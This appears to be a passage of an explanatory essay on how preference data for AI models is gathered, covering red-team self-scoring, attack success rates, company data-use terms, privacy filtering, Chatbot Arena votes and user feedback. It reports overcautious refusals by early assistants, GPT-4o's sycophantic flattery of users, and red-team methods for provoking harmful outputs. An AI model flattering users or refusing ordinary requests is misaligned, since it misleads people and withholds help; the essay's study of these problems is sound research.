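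This gap doesn't show that the attackers were wrong. Reviewers who read the same conversation are all missing the same information about its author's purpose, so they can agree on a mistaken reading. They may also have developed a common standard, because they all came from Upwork and shared a Slack channel where they could ask questions and discuss examples, while most attackers came from Mechanical Turk. Kappa also doesn't show whether attackers exaggerated or understated their success, since either would lower it by the same amount.

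It isn't always obvious whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues identified 916 attacks that tried to obtain personal information, and when they checked some of the results, they found addresses that the assistant had apparently made up. Two raters who both understood such a conversation could still disagree about what counts as success. One could call the attack successful because the assistant was willing to give out what looked like a private address, while the other could call it a failure because nobody's address had been revealed.

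### Knowledge, pride and pay

The attacker's main advantage over a reviewer is knowing the goal of the attack. Suppose an attacker wants help deceiving an elderly relative, and the assistant replies with friendly advice about discussing money. A reviewer may see nothing wrong with the advice, but the attacker can see that it is what a fraudster would need. A reviewer may also count an attack as a success because the assistant said something rude, even if the rude remark has nothing to do with the attacker's plan.

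Self-scoring also means fewer people have to read disturbing material. Attackers could choose subjects they could tolerate, whereas reviewers had to read conversations they hadn't written. Anthropic gave the review task only to Upwork workers it had closer contact with, and let them preview and skip conversations. In a survey, reviewers reported little distress.

However, people may overrate their own work. Ganguli and colleagues didn't measure pride, but they report that red-teamers enjoyed the task and were motivated by making AI less harmful, so many of them probably wanted to find harmful responses. If pride did affect the ratings, it didn't stop red-teamers from admitting failure. The ratings peaked at 0, for an unsuccessful attack, and at 4, and the peak at 0 was larger.

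Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. This gave them no direct financial reason to exaggerate their success, but it created a different problem by rewarding speed. A worker who completed four sets an hour instead of two earned $30 to $38 instead of $15 to $19. Some workers reused a template, changing only a word or two between attacks, and could produce many attacks without thinking about whether each was useful.

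Templates can distort a success rate even if every worker rates honestly. Suppose 800 varied attacks succeed 40% of the time and 200 copies of one weak attack succeed 15% of the time. The overall rate is 35%, which understates how often the varied attacks succeed. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others. They repeated their comparison of the assistants after adjusting for these differences and for how harmful each planned attack was, and the main results held.

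Some attacks required specialist knowledge to judge, and the researchers didn't know whether the workers had it. If a worker asks for instructions for making a weapon, a confident answer full of technical terms may look like a complete success even if the instructions would never work. The worker's choices can then train the reward model to score answers with more jargon as more harmful. This may not matter much to a developer who wants the assistant to decline all such requests, but it makes workers' ratings of their own attacks a poor measure of danger.

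Workers' lack of expertise also affects which attacks they think to try. The models' training data included computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. In their own informal tests, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attacks that only an expert could judge.

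### Why the conversations contained few good responses

Picking the more harmful of two responses gives the reward model the same information about that pair as picking the less harmful one. Which one raters are told to pick matters because it affects the rest of the conversation.

Suppose each response has a 50% chance of being harmful. A worker who always keeps the worse of two responses will keep a harmful one 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the two is harmful. The chance of reaching the fourth turn with no harmful response in the conversation is then 0.25³, or 1.6%. For a worker who always keeps the better response, the chance is 0.75³, or 42%. The gap could be wider in practice, because an assistant that has already said something harmful may be more likely to do so again.

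Anthropic's red-team data therefore contains many conversations that go badly and very few in which the assistant handles a difficult person well for several turns. Bai and colleagues wrote that, beyond the first turn, their assistants never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like. The data mostly showed the assistants what to avoid.

The assistants could earn a very good score just by recognising a harmful request and briefly refusing it, which is easier to learn than being helpful. During training, their scores on red-team prompts rose to the top of the range covered by the reward model's comparison data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within it. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

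The researchers wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they informally called a "hostage negotiator". They partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but this couldn't supply the missing examples.

Bai and colleagues originally asked workers to choose the response that moved the conversation in a worse direction, so that they could push the assistant as far as possible and reveal its worst failures. They later advised other developers to have workers mainly choose the response that moves the conversation in a better direction. A developer who follows this advice will probably find fewer of the worst failures.

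The advice is also hard to follow. In early trials, workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful responses and then pick the least harmful one, which often led to errors in the data. Bai and colleagues concluded that the task needed clearer instructions. Giving the two jobs to different people would be another solution, but the attacker would then have to wait at each turn for someone else to choose.

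### Giving the judgment to someone else

*Bot-Adversarial Dialogue*, an earlier dataset of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke offensive responses, has a separate label for each of the model's responses. Unlike a single rating for the whole attack, these labels show where a conversation went wrong. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the dataset's raters also had low agreement, so judging one response at a time doesn't eliminate disagreement.

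Bai and colleagues used the dataset to test a reward model trained on their own workers' choices. The model scored responses labelled harmful clearly lower than the others, so what it had learned from Anthropic's attackers carried over, at least broadly, to other people's conversations and labels.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) went further in separating the two roles. In January 2024, researchers at Google collected 8,360 conversations from 227 red-teamers. Annotators and arbitrators filled another 308 roles, and some of them also worked as red-teamers. Nobody saw the same conversation twice, so red-teamers could not review their own attacks.

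Red-teamers received detailed assignments. Each named a rule from the company's safety policy to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target. Because the aim was written down in advance, less of it existed only in the attacker's head. After the conversation, the attacker recorded whether the assistant had broken the rule, but the main judgment came from others:

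1. Two annotators rated whether the assistant had broken the rule, on a four-point scale, and explained their ratings in writing.
2. If they were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and an explanation of their own.
3. The researchers kept all the ratings, including those the third person disagreed with.

The researchers tried to match annotators to the subject. Medical professionals judged attacks about medicine, fact-checkers judged attacks about public affairs, and members of the targeted group judged most attacks on that group. Members of the group said that the assistant had broken the rule more often than people outside it did. The members' rate was 45%, while the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in its text and 39% in its table. The table's figure seems more likely, since it is closer to the outsiders' separate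 rates for hate speech and stereotypes, which were both 41%. Members' rates were 50% for hate speech and 44% for stereotypes, and only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant.

These results matter for Anthropic's data because 94 of the 115 attackers who answered a demographic survey described themselves as white. When attackers tried to provoke insults against groups other than their own, they may have missed indirect references or supposedly positive stereotypes. In STAR, members of the targeted group marked these as violations more often than outsiders did.

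In STAR, attackers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than others. Belonging to the group seems to have helped people recognise harm more than it helped them provoke it, which somewhat supports choosing attackers and judges separately.

The written explanations also showed that annotators disagreed about how to judge a conversation, apart from any differences in perception. Some thought that a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and others didn't. Some blamed the attacker when the assistant had behaved well at first and produced harmful content only after being tricked. A red-teamer would count that as a success, so a red-teamer and a reviewer could give different ratings without either exaggerating.

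Another approach keeps only the comparisons on which separate judges agree. Kundu and colleagues tested reward models on 500 comparisons for which four workers had independently picked the same response as less harmful. This makes the labels more reliable but removes most of the hard comparisons. Suppose workers have a 95% chance of picking the less harmful response in clear comparisons and guess in unclear ones. All four would agree on about 81% of the clear comparisons and, by chance, on 12.5% of the unclear ones.

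Anthropic has also replaced the human judge with a language model. In the method that *Constitutional AI* introduced, workers still supply red-team prompts, but a model compares the responses using a written principle. Kundu and colleagues had 42,496 prompts from workers and another 154,005 that a model had written to imitate them. Training on those prompts no longer used the workers' own choices about harm.

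Kundu and colleagues trained one of their reward models only on a language model's judgments about which response was better for humanity. On the 500 unanimous comparisons, it did better than a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which suggests that a developer can get useful judgments of harm without asking attackers. But the two reward models differed in their training prompts as well as their judges, and the test left out the contested cases where an attacker's knowledge would matter most.

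### What a success rate measures

The 35% from Anthropic's workers is an early example of an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that researchers now routinely use such rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack method works better than another. They argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

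One reason attack success rates are hard to compare is that studies give attackers different numbers of tries. In a published comparison, one attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests with 392 tries at each, and another succeeded on 31% with one try at each. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the gap is very little evidence of which method is better.

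Anthropic's task has a mild form of the same problem. Ganguli and colleagues showed two responses at each turn partly because it gave workers twice as many chances to find harmful behaviour. Suppose each response independently has a 10% chance of being harmful. Over four turns, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response is 34% with one response per turn and 57% with two. The 35% therefore can't be compared directly with a rate from a study that showed one response per turn, or with an ordinary user's risk.

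Attacks also have to represent the behaviour that a developer wants to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found that many were innocuous, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly breach OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A high success rate on such prompts mostly shows that the model answers reasonable questions.

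Anthropic's attacks were generally more hostile than that, but they still differed from the conversations that users report. Weidinger and colleagues took samples of red-team conversations and of conversations that users of a Google system had flagged for bad behaviour, and sorted them into 20 groups by meaning. A group of requests for help with malicious acts contained about 21% of the Anthropic sample and 0.4% of the flagged conversations. A group about advice and recommendations contained 0.5% of the Anthropic sample and 30% of the flagged conversations. Users may flag a response because it is useless or an unnecessary refusal, so the two collections record different kinds of failure, and a low attack success rate wouldn't show that an assistant rarely gives users bad responses.

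The judge's mistakes matter as well. If s is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate will on average be

$$\text{reported rate} = h s + f(1 - s)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and a judge is right 80% of the time about both, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

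The same arithmetic could explain why workers' ratings showed no improvement in Anthropic's larger assistants. Suppose attacks really succeeded 40% of the time on a small assistant and 30% on a large one, and workers recognised 90% of their successes on both. If they wrongly counted 5% of their failures against the small assistant as successes, and 17% against the large one, they would report a success rate of about 39% for each. There is no evidence that workers did this, and the reviews can't show whether they did, because reviewers read only attacks on the largest models.

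Many studies now use simple text matching or another language model, rather than attackers or other people, to judge whether an attack succeeded. This avoids bias from attackers' pride, but these methods still make errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often misclassified a safe style of response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Few studies report their judge's accuracy for each model they test.

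Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define success before they start, compare success rates only when attackers had equivalent chances, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. For a self-scored dataset, this would mean having other people review a sample of attacks on every assistant, using the attacker's written plan. Red-teamers who only want to find failures need much less, since one confirmed harmful response is enough to show a developer a problem to fix.

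## When companies may use customers' prompts

Before a contractor can choose between two versions of the tenant's email, the company running the assistant has to store her conversation and let the contractor read it. The company might then train a reward model on the contractor's choice or publish the tenant's prompt in a dataset. Each of these is a separate use of her data, and permission for one doesn't imply permission for the others.

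To use customers' prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI relied on a notice that appeared whenever customers used an InstructGPT model in its Playground. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI used the notice to tell customers their data could be used for training, but it doesn't mention contractors reading the prompts. OpenAI left out production data, much of which would have come from people using another company's product, who would never have seen the notice. In the paper's main text, the researchers printed imitations of customers' prompts instead of real ones.

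### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms in 2026

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* set out each company's main rules. The table gives the terms for mid to late 2026, taken from these pages and the companies' pages on storage and access.

| | ChatGPT, personal accounts | Claude, personal accounts | OpenAI, business and API | Anthropic, business and API |
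|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Depends on a setting that the user chooses at sign-up and can change | No, unless the organisation opts in | No, unless the customer gives permission |
| Storage | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat, with exceptions | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | API: usually up to 30 days, to monitor abuse | API: usually up to 30 days |
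| Who may read it | Authorised staff and outside providers, for safety, support, legal matters and (unless the user opts out) improving models | A few staff involved in training, if the user allows it; staff enforcing the rules | API: authorised staff and specialised contractors | Staff, for a published list of reasons |
| Feedback buttons | May release the whole conversation for training, even after an opt-out | The same; Anthropic keeps it for 5 years | Off in the Playground until the organisation's owner turns them on | Anthropic keeps the feedback data for 5 years |
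| Safety flags | OpenAI may keep and investigate the conversation | Kept for up to 2 years; may train safety models, even after an opt-out | May be kept for longer than 30 days | Kept for up to 2 years |

OpenAI states that it may send selected portions of people's content to outside providers for data annotation, under confidentiality and security obligations. Third-party rating depends on this kind of sharing. Anthropic describes narrower access. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates conversations from the user's ID before anyone reviews them, and only a small number of personnel involved in training can see them. It doesn't specify there whether these personnel include contractors.

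Separating a conversation from its author protects the author but gives raters less context. If the tenant had discussed the tribunal with Claude in another conversation a week earlier, a rater reviewing her request to shorten the email couldn't look that conversation up. Anthropic also leaves raw content from connected services, such as Google Drive, out of its training data unless the user copies it into the conversation. If she had asked Claude to shorten a letter stored in her Drive, the data might contain her request without the letter.

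A company may be allowed to store business customers' prompts but not to train on them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required customers to let it keep conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can only be detected across many requests. But Anthropic still needs the customer's express permission to train on what it keeps, according to its *API and data retention*. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI enterprise privacy* also interprets OpenAI's terms as letting specialised contractors see API data, although OpenAI doesn't train on that data by default.

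### How the defaults changed

OpenAI couldn't collect InstructGPT's prompts in the same way today. McKay reports in *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* that data sent through the API before 1 March 2023 could have been used to train models. Since then, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on API data by default, including data from the Playground.

An organisation's owner can still choose to share data with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes two settings for this. One adds a "thumbs down" button to responses in the Playground, which members of the organisation can use to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point. The other shares everything that passes through selected projects, including the prompts of people who use the organisation's product. The organisation must confirm that it has the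 permissions needed to share this data. If the tenant used a housing charity's chatbot built on OpenAI's API, the charity would decide whether to share her prompt, and she might never see a setting that controls this.

In its privacy policy effective June 2024, Anthropic said it wouldn't train on conversations from personal accounts unless its safety systems had flagged them, the user had reported them (for example, through feedback) or the user had explicitly opted in. On 28 August 2025, it announced that it would ask everyone with a personal account whether it could use their conversations for training. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

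The new terms applied to conversations that users started or resumed after accepting them. For example, if a tenant wrote to Claude about her boiler in July and resumed that conversation after accepting the new terms, they would cover it.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions have some support. Users had to make a selection, but the policy clause that ConductAtlas quotes lets Anthropic train on conversations "unless you opt out through your account settings". The design probably matters more than the label, because Anthropic's users had to respond to a question, whereas a person who never opens ChatGPT's settings remains opted in to OpenAI's training without having considered it. It is unclear how many of Anthropic's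 users read the question closely.

When a ChatGPT user opts out, OpenAI stops using new conversations for training. Anthropic excludes old conversations as well as new ones from future training when a Claude user turns the setting off, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Turning it off doesn't affect training runs already under way or models Anthropic has already trained.

Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026, adding details about connected apps, identity checks and participants in its research. The company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that users can still control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models.

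### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. A company that may store a chat to detect fraud, for example, isn't automatically entitled to train on it. Possible bases include consent and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh. People can object when a company relies on legitimate interest. Health information and some other sensitive data have stricter rules.

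Regulators have applied these requirements to chatbots. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train models. OpenAI restored ChatGPT there about a month later, after making several changes, including adding a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing AI models but said each case must be assessed individually. A developer in Europe may therefore be able to train on conversations without asking each user to opt in, if it can justify the use and lets people object.

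The tenant's choice of setting also doesn't resolve how her landlord's data may be used, since her email includes his name, address and alleged failings. Anthropic has a separate policy for people who don't use Claude but whose data may be in its training or services. They may have rights over that data, but to use them the landlord would first have to know or suspect that his tenant had pasted in the email.

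Sometimes the law requires a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI must also report apparent child sexual abuse material. According to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible examples for manual review, even when a customer's contract otherwise rules out storage. Neither duty gives OpenAI a right to train on the data it keeps.

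### Whose prompts are missing

A developer that follows these terms collects prompts mainly from personal accounts. Some of these prompts involve professional work, because people use personal accounts for their jobs, and both companies can train on coding sessions from those accounts. But the data will probably include prompts from a programmer's side project on a personal account and not those from a team working on a bank's payment system under a business contract.

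Prompts from customers with the most sensitive work may be the hardest to collect. OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses from organisations with "zero data retention" and doesn't let them join its sharing programmes. Its Enterprise customers can't turn on the setting that shares all inputs and outputs. Some organisations avoid any service that stores their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it didn't want to expose its private questions. Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary exemption.

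OpenAI gives some organisations free tokens for sharing their data. They can get up to 1 million tokens a day across a group of larger models and 10 million across a group of smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts in the lower usage tiers. The offer probably attracts small developers who want to save money. It doesn't cover requests that use tools, such as web search, so they have less reason to share the work of agents that search or run programs. An organisation can also share one project and keep others private. It might well share a prototype and withhold the product its customers use, which would give OpenAI data rather like the old Playground data.

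Among personal accounts, the people who opt out may also have different needs from those who don't. The pages on which OpenAI and Anthropic explain these settings give no opt-out rates. Without a rate, outsiders can't tell how much opt-outs could distort the prompt distribution. Suppose a company wants to know what share of all prompts are about health. The share is

$$p = (1 - q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,p_{\text{out}}$$

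Here q is the share of prompts that the company can't use because customers opted out, p_in is the share about health among the prompts it can use, and p_out is the share about health among those it can't. If q is 20%, p_in is 8% and p_out is 18%, the true share about health is 10%, so the company's data understates it by a fifth.

The company may not know p_out, but it must lie between 0 and 100%. This limits the possible error:

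| Prompts lost to opt-outs | Share about health in the usable data | Possible share among all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 7.6% to 12.6% |
| 30% | 8% | 5.6% to 35.6% |

A published opt-out rate would therefore be informative even if nobody knew anything else about the people who opted out. But it would have to count prompts as well as people. If 10% of users opt out and each writes three times as many prompts as other users, they account for 25% of all prompts.

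People can also withhold individual conversations. Neither company trains on conversations in its private mode (Temporary Chat in ChatGPT, incognito chats in Claude). The tenant might leave training on when she asks about recipes and travel plans but use a private chat for her dispute with the landlord. She would count as someone who allows training, but the training data would lack the request that depended most on her circumstances.

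A ChatGPT user who has opted out of training may still release a whole conversation for it by clicking "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on one response. These conversations come from people who care enough to rate a response, and perhaps from people who don't realise how much they are sharing.

### Removing personal details

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce the personal information in their training data. A company can remove a whole prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or hide the personal details and keep the rest. Anthropic says it uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", which could include either method.

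Removing whole prompts because they contain personal details changes the mix of topics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts concern a legal, medical or financial problem, and 60 of those contain personal details, as do 90 of the other 900. If the developer removes all 150 prompts with personal details, 40 prompts about such problems and 810 others remain. The share about legal, medical or financial problems falls from 10% to 4.7%. The 40 that remain are also likely to be more general, such as a question about how long landlords usually have to make repairs.

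Hiding details keeps the prompt but can change which response looks better. Suppose the tenant's draft mentions complaints on 3 March and 24 March, and a filter replaces both dates with the word "DATE". The 140-word response, which she preferred because it kept those dates, now contains the same placeholder twice. A rater could easily take the placeholders for clutter and choose the 60-word response. Labelling the dates "DATE 1" and "DATE 2" would at least show that there were two complaints. Moving both dates by the same number of days would also preserve the three weeks between them, which might matter to a tribunal.

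Removing place names causes a similar difficulty. A filter that removes the tenant's town and country makes her harder to identify, but it may also hide which country's housing law applies. If it does, a housing lawyer rating the responses can't tell which one is correct. Replacing the address with "a town in Scotland" would keep what the lawyer needs, but the filter would have to detect that the country matters.

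Some details never reach the filter because users leave them out. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use. Anthropic recommends care with health records, financial details and confidential documents. This is sensible advice, but a tenant who follows it might leave out the tribunal or describe her draft instead of pasting it in, and then both the assistant and the rater would have less information.

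### Measuring use without showing the conversations

A developer can learn how often people make each kind of request without showing raters the requests. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, uses Claude to summarise individual conversations, groups similar summaries, and then uses Claude to describe each group. Analysts see descriptions such as "help with letters to landlords" and the number of conversations in each group.

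Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* lists safeguards. Clio leaves out private details, requires groups to reach a minimum size and automatically checks that the results don't reveal information about individuals or small groups of customers. It doesn't give Anthropic's employees access to the raw conversations.

Anthropic's terms treat this kind of analysis separately from training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company may anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics if the contract permits it. Anthropic could therefore compile aggregate figures on some data that it can't train on. A developer could use such figures to give more weight to underrepresented kinds of comparisons, or to pay workers to write more prompts of those kinds.

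Workers who wrote prompts from Clio's descriptions would be doing much the same job as the contractors who wrote InstructGPT's "user-based" prompts from waitlist applications. Real users' requests would determine how many prompts asked for a letter to a landlord, but the workers would invent details such as a broken boiler, the dates and the reason for writing.

The minimum group size also hides rare requests. Suppose a developer analyses 100,000 conversations and drops groups with fewer than 50. A kind of request that makes up 0.02% of use would appear only 20 times, so the developer would drop it. If there were 500 such kinds, they would make up 10% of all use. Merging them into larger groups would keep them in the total, but the groups' descriptions might be too general for a worker to know what to write.

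### What paid authors agree to

Someone paid to write prompts can give more specific consent than a customer. Before writing anything, they can find out who will read their prompts, whether a company will train on them and whether researchers will publish them, and then choose a subject they don't mind sharing. A customer may have answered a question about training a year earlier, on a screen that also asked them to accept new terms, and may not think of it when pasting a letter from a landlord into a chat.

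The same awareness gives people paid to write prompts a reason to leave out debts, illnesses, family quarrels and offensive messages, which are rare in PRISM. WildChat's users also agreed to publication, so using real users' prompts doesn't avoid this problem in a public dataset.

Payment doesn't make consent complete, because a worker who needs the money may accept terms they dislike, and nobody can recall a public dataset once other people have copied it. For private data, a customer may have more control than a paid worker, because a Claude user can withdraw old conversations from future training.

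Paid authors have one clear advantage when a prompt involves somebody else. A customer who writes about a dispute with her landlord can agree to share her own side, but she can't consent for the landlord. A paid author can make up a landlord, so the contractors who judge the prompt, and anyone who later downloads it, learn nothing about a real one.

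## Designs that combine real prompts with the author's judgment

The tenant has a real email to send and knows why the dates matter, so a developer that wants both a realistic prompt and an informed judgment could ask her which version she prefers. Some companies and researchers do ask users directly. Others infer users' opinions from what they write next, pay people to bring tasks from their own lives, or combine several sources.

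| Design | Who writes the prompt | Who judges | New source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and feedback buttons | A user | The same user | Few people respond, some may cheat, and people may reward flattery |
| Follow-up messages | A user | A language model, which infers the user's opinion from the next message | The model may misread the message, and many people don't write one |
| Participants' own tasks | A paid participant, or whoever gave them the task | The participant | People leave out what they can't share |
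| Mixed sources | Users and workers | Authors, strangers or both | The sources may conflict, and the developer must decide which to trust |

### Votes from people with their own questions

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor who can't choose between the first two responses can keep talking to both models and vote later. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. By contrast, about 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's data.

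The voters still aren't a fair sample of people who use assistants. Chiang and colleagues estimated that more than a million people had visited the site by March 2024, so most never voted, though some had come only for its ordinary chat mode. Votes jumped when the site added models or updated its ranking, which suggests many voters were mainly interested in the models. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns before the vote, so the site provides little evidence about long conversations.

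Anyone can vote, including people who want a particular model to win. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and the researchers filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. They also proposed a test for suspicious voters, which compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. For a vote in favour of model B,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{earlier votes for B}}{1 + \text{all earlier votes}}$$

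Suppose 99 people have compared models A and B, and four of them chose B. A new vote for B gets p = 5/100, or 0.05. One unpopular vote means very little, but a long run of them is unlikely to be chance. However, an honest voter who mostly needs long, formal letters could produce the same run by repeatedly choosing a model that other people find wordy. If the site discarded those votes, it would lose evidence of the unusual needs that strangers are most likely to miss.

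### Feedback buttons

A "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" button interrupts people less than a vote between responses, because they see only one response and can ignore the button. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) notes that users rarely give explicit feedback. There seems to be no public figure for how often people click these buttons in the major assistants.

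A low response rate matters most when satisfied and dissatisfied people click at different rates. Suppose an assistant gives 900 good responses and 100 bad ones. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click, there are nine positive clicks and ten negative ones, so 47% of the feedback is positive. If a new button design then doubles the click rate among satisfied users, the positive share rises to 64%, although the responses are no better.

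A click also doesn't compare the response with an alternative. If the tenant gives the 60-word email a thumbs down, the developer learns that she disliked it but not that she would have preferred the 140-word one.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. If a tenant said she would stop paying rent until her landlord fixed the boiler, a model like this might praise her courage without mentioning that she could be evicted.

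According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

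In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

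Adding new signals can weaken an old one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest response 1.0 and an agreeable one 0.4, while the buttons' signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the buttons have 25% of the weight, the honest response wins by 0.80 to about 0.53. If a second new signal gives the same scores as the buttons and also gets 25%, the primary signal's weight falls to 50% and the agreeable response wins by 0.65 to 0.60. Either new signal would have looked harmless if tested separately.

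These numbers are invented. OpenAI didn't publish its weights or show what happened when it removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the buttons contributed to the problem.

User feedback also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results of this and most other tests were good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched anyway because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

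OpenAI had therefore used people's immediate reactions both to train the model and to check it. If a model has learned to win approval by agreeing with people, a test that measures approval will probably make it look better. The expert testers may have had an advantage because they weren't asking for reassurance about their own problems. A third-party rater has a similar advantage when judging the tenant's plan to stop paying rent.

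OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A tenant might like an agreeable response today and regret it when an eviction notice arrives, but a feedback button beside the response records only the first opinion.

### What the next message reveals

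Suppose the assistant gives the tenant the 60-word email and she replies, "Put the dates of my complaints back in." She has rejected the response and explained why, in a message she would have written anyway. Her message also reveals some context missing from her first prompt.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the *WildFeedback* preference dataset from users' reactions to responses in real conversations. They gave GPT-4 lists of signs that a user was satisfied, such as thanks, or dissatisfied, such as a request for a revision, and had it look for them in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. When a user seemed dissatisfied, the researchers treated the previous response as the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new response as the preferred one. This produced 20,281 comparisons.

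The users never saw the responses that the dataset labels as better. Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs by giving GPT-4 the summary of what the user wanted and asking it to choose the better response. GPT-4 chose the response labeled better more than 70% of the time when GPT-4 had written that response, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. They discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check.

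Estimates of how often people give feedback in this way vary widely. Shi and colleagues found it in about 13% of the conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified individual WildChat messages and found that 26.5% were new attempts that included feedback and only 1.25% were praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled a small sample by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30 out of 34 WildChat conversations.

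Studies define feedback differently, so a request for more detail can count as feedback in one and a new question in another. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Most WildChat conversations end after one turn, so many users leave no follow-up message to classify. A user who stops there may be satisfied or may have given up. Users who do reply are more often unhappy than happy. Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447.

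A developer who simply rewarded the responses that users praised could make an assistant easier to misuse. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. Shi and colleagues told the models writing their improved responses to keep those responses safe, but they acknowledge that this isn't foolproof.

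### Training on follow-up messages

Models trained on Shi and colleagues' data improved on standard tests. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, the length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with no feedback from users, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on users' follow-ups. For another model, Qwen 2, training on UltraFeedback gave a slightly higher win rate than training on Shi and colleagues' data (40.6% against 39.4%).

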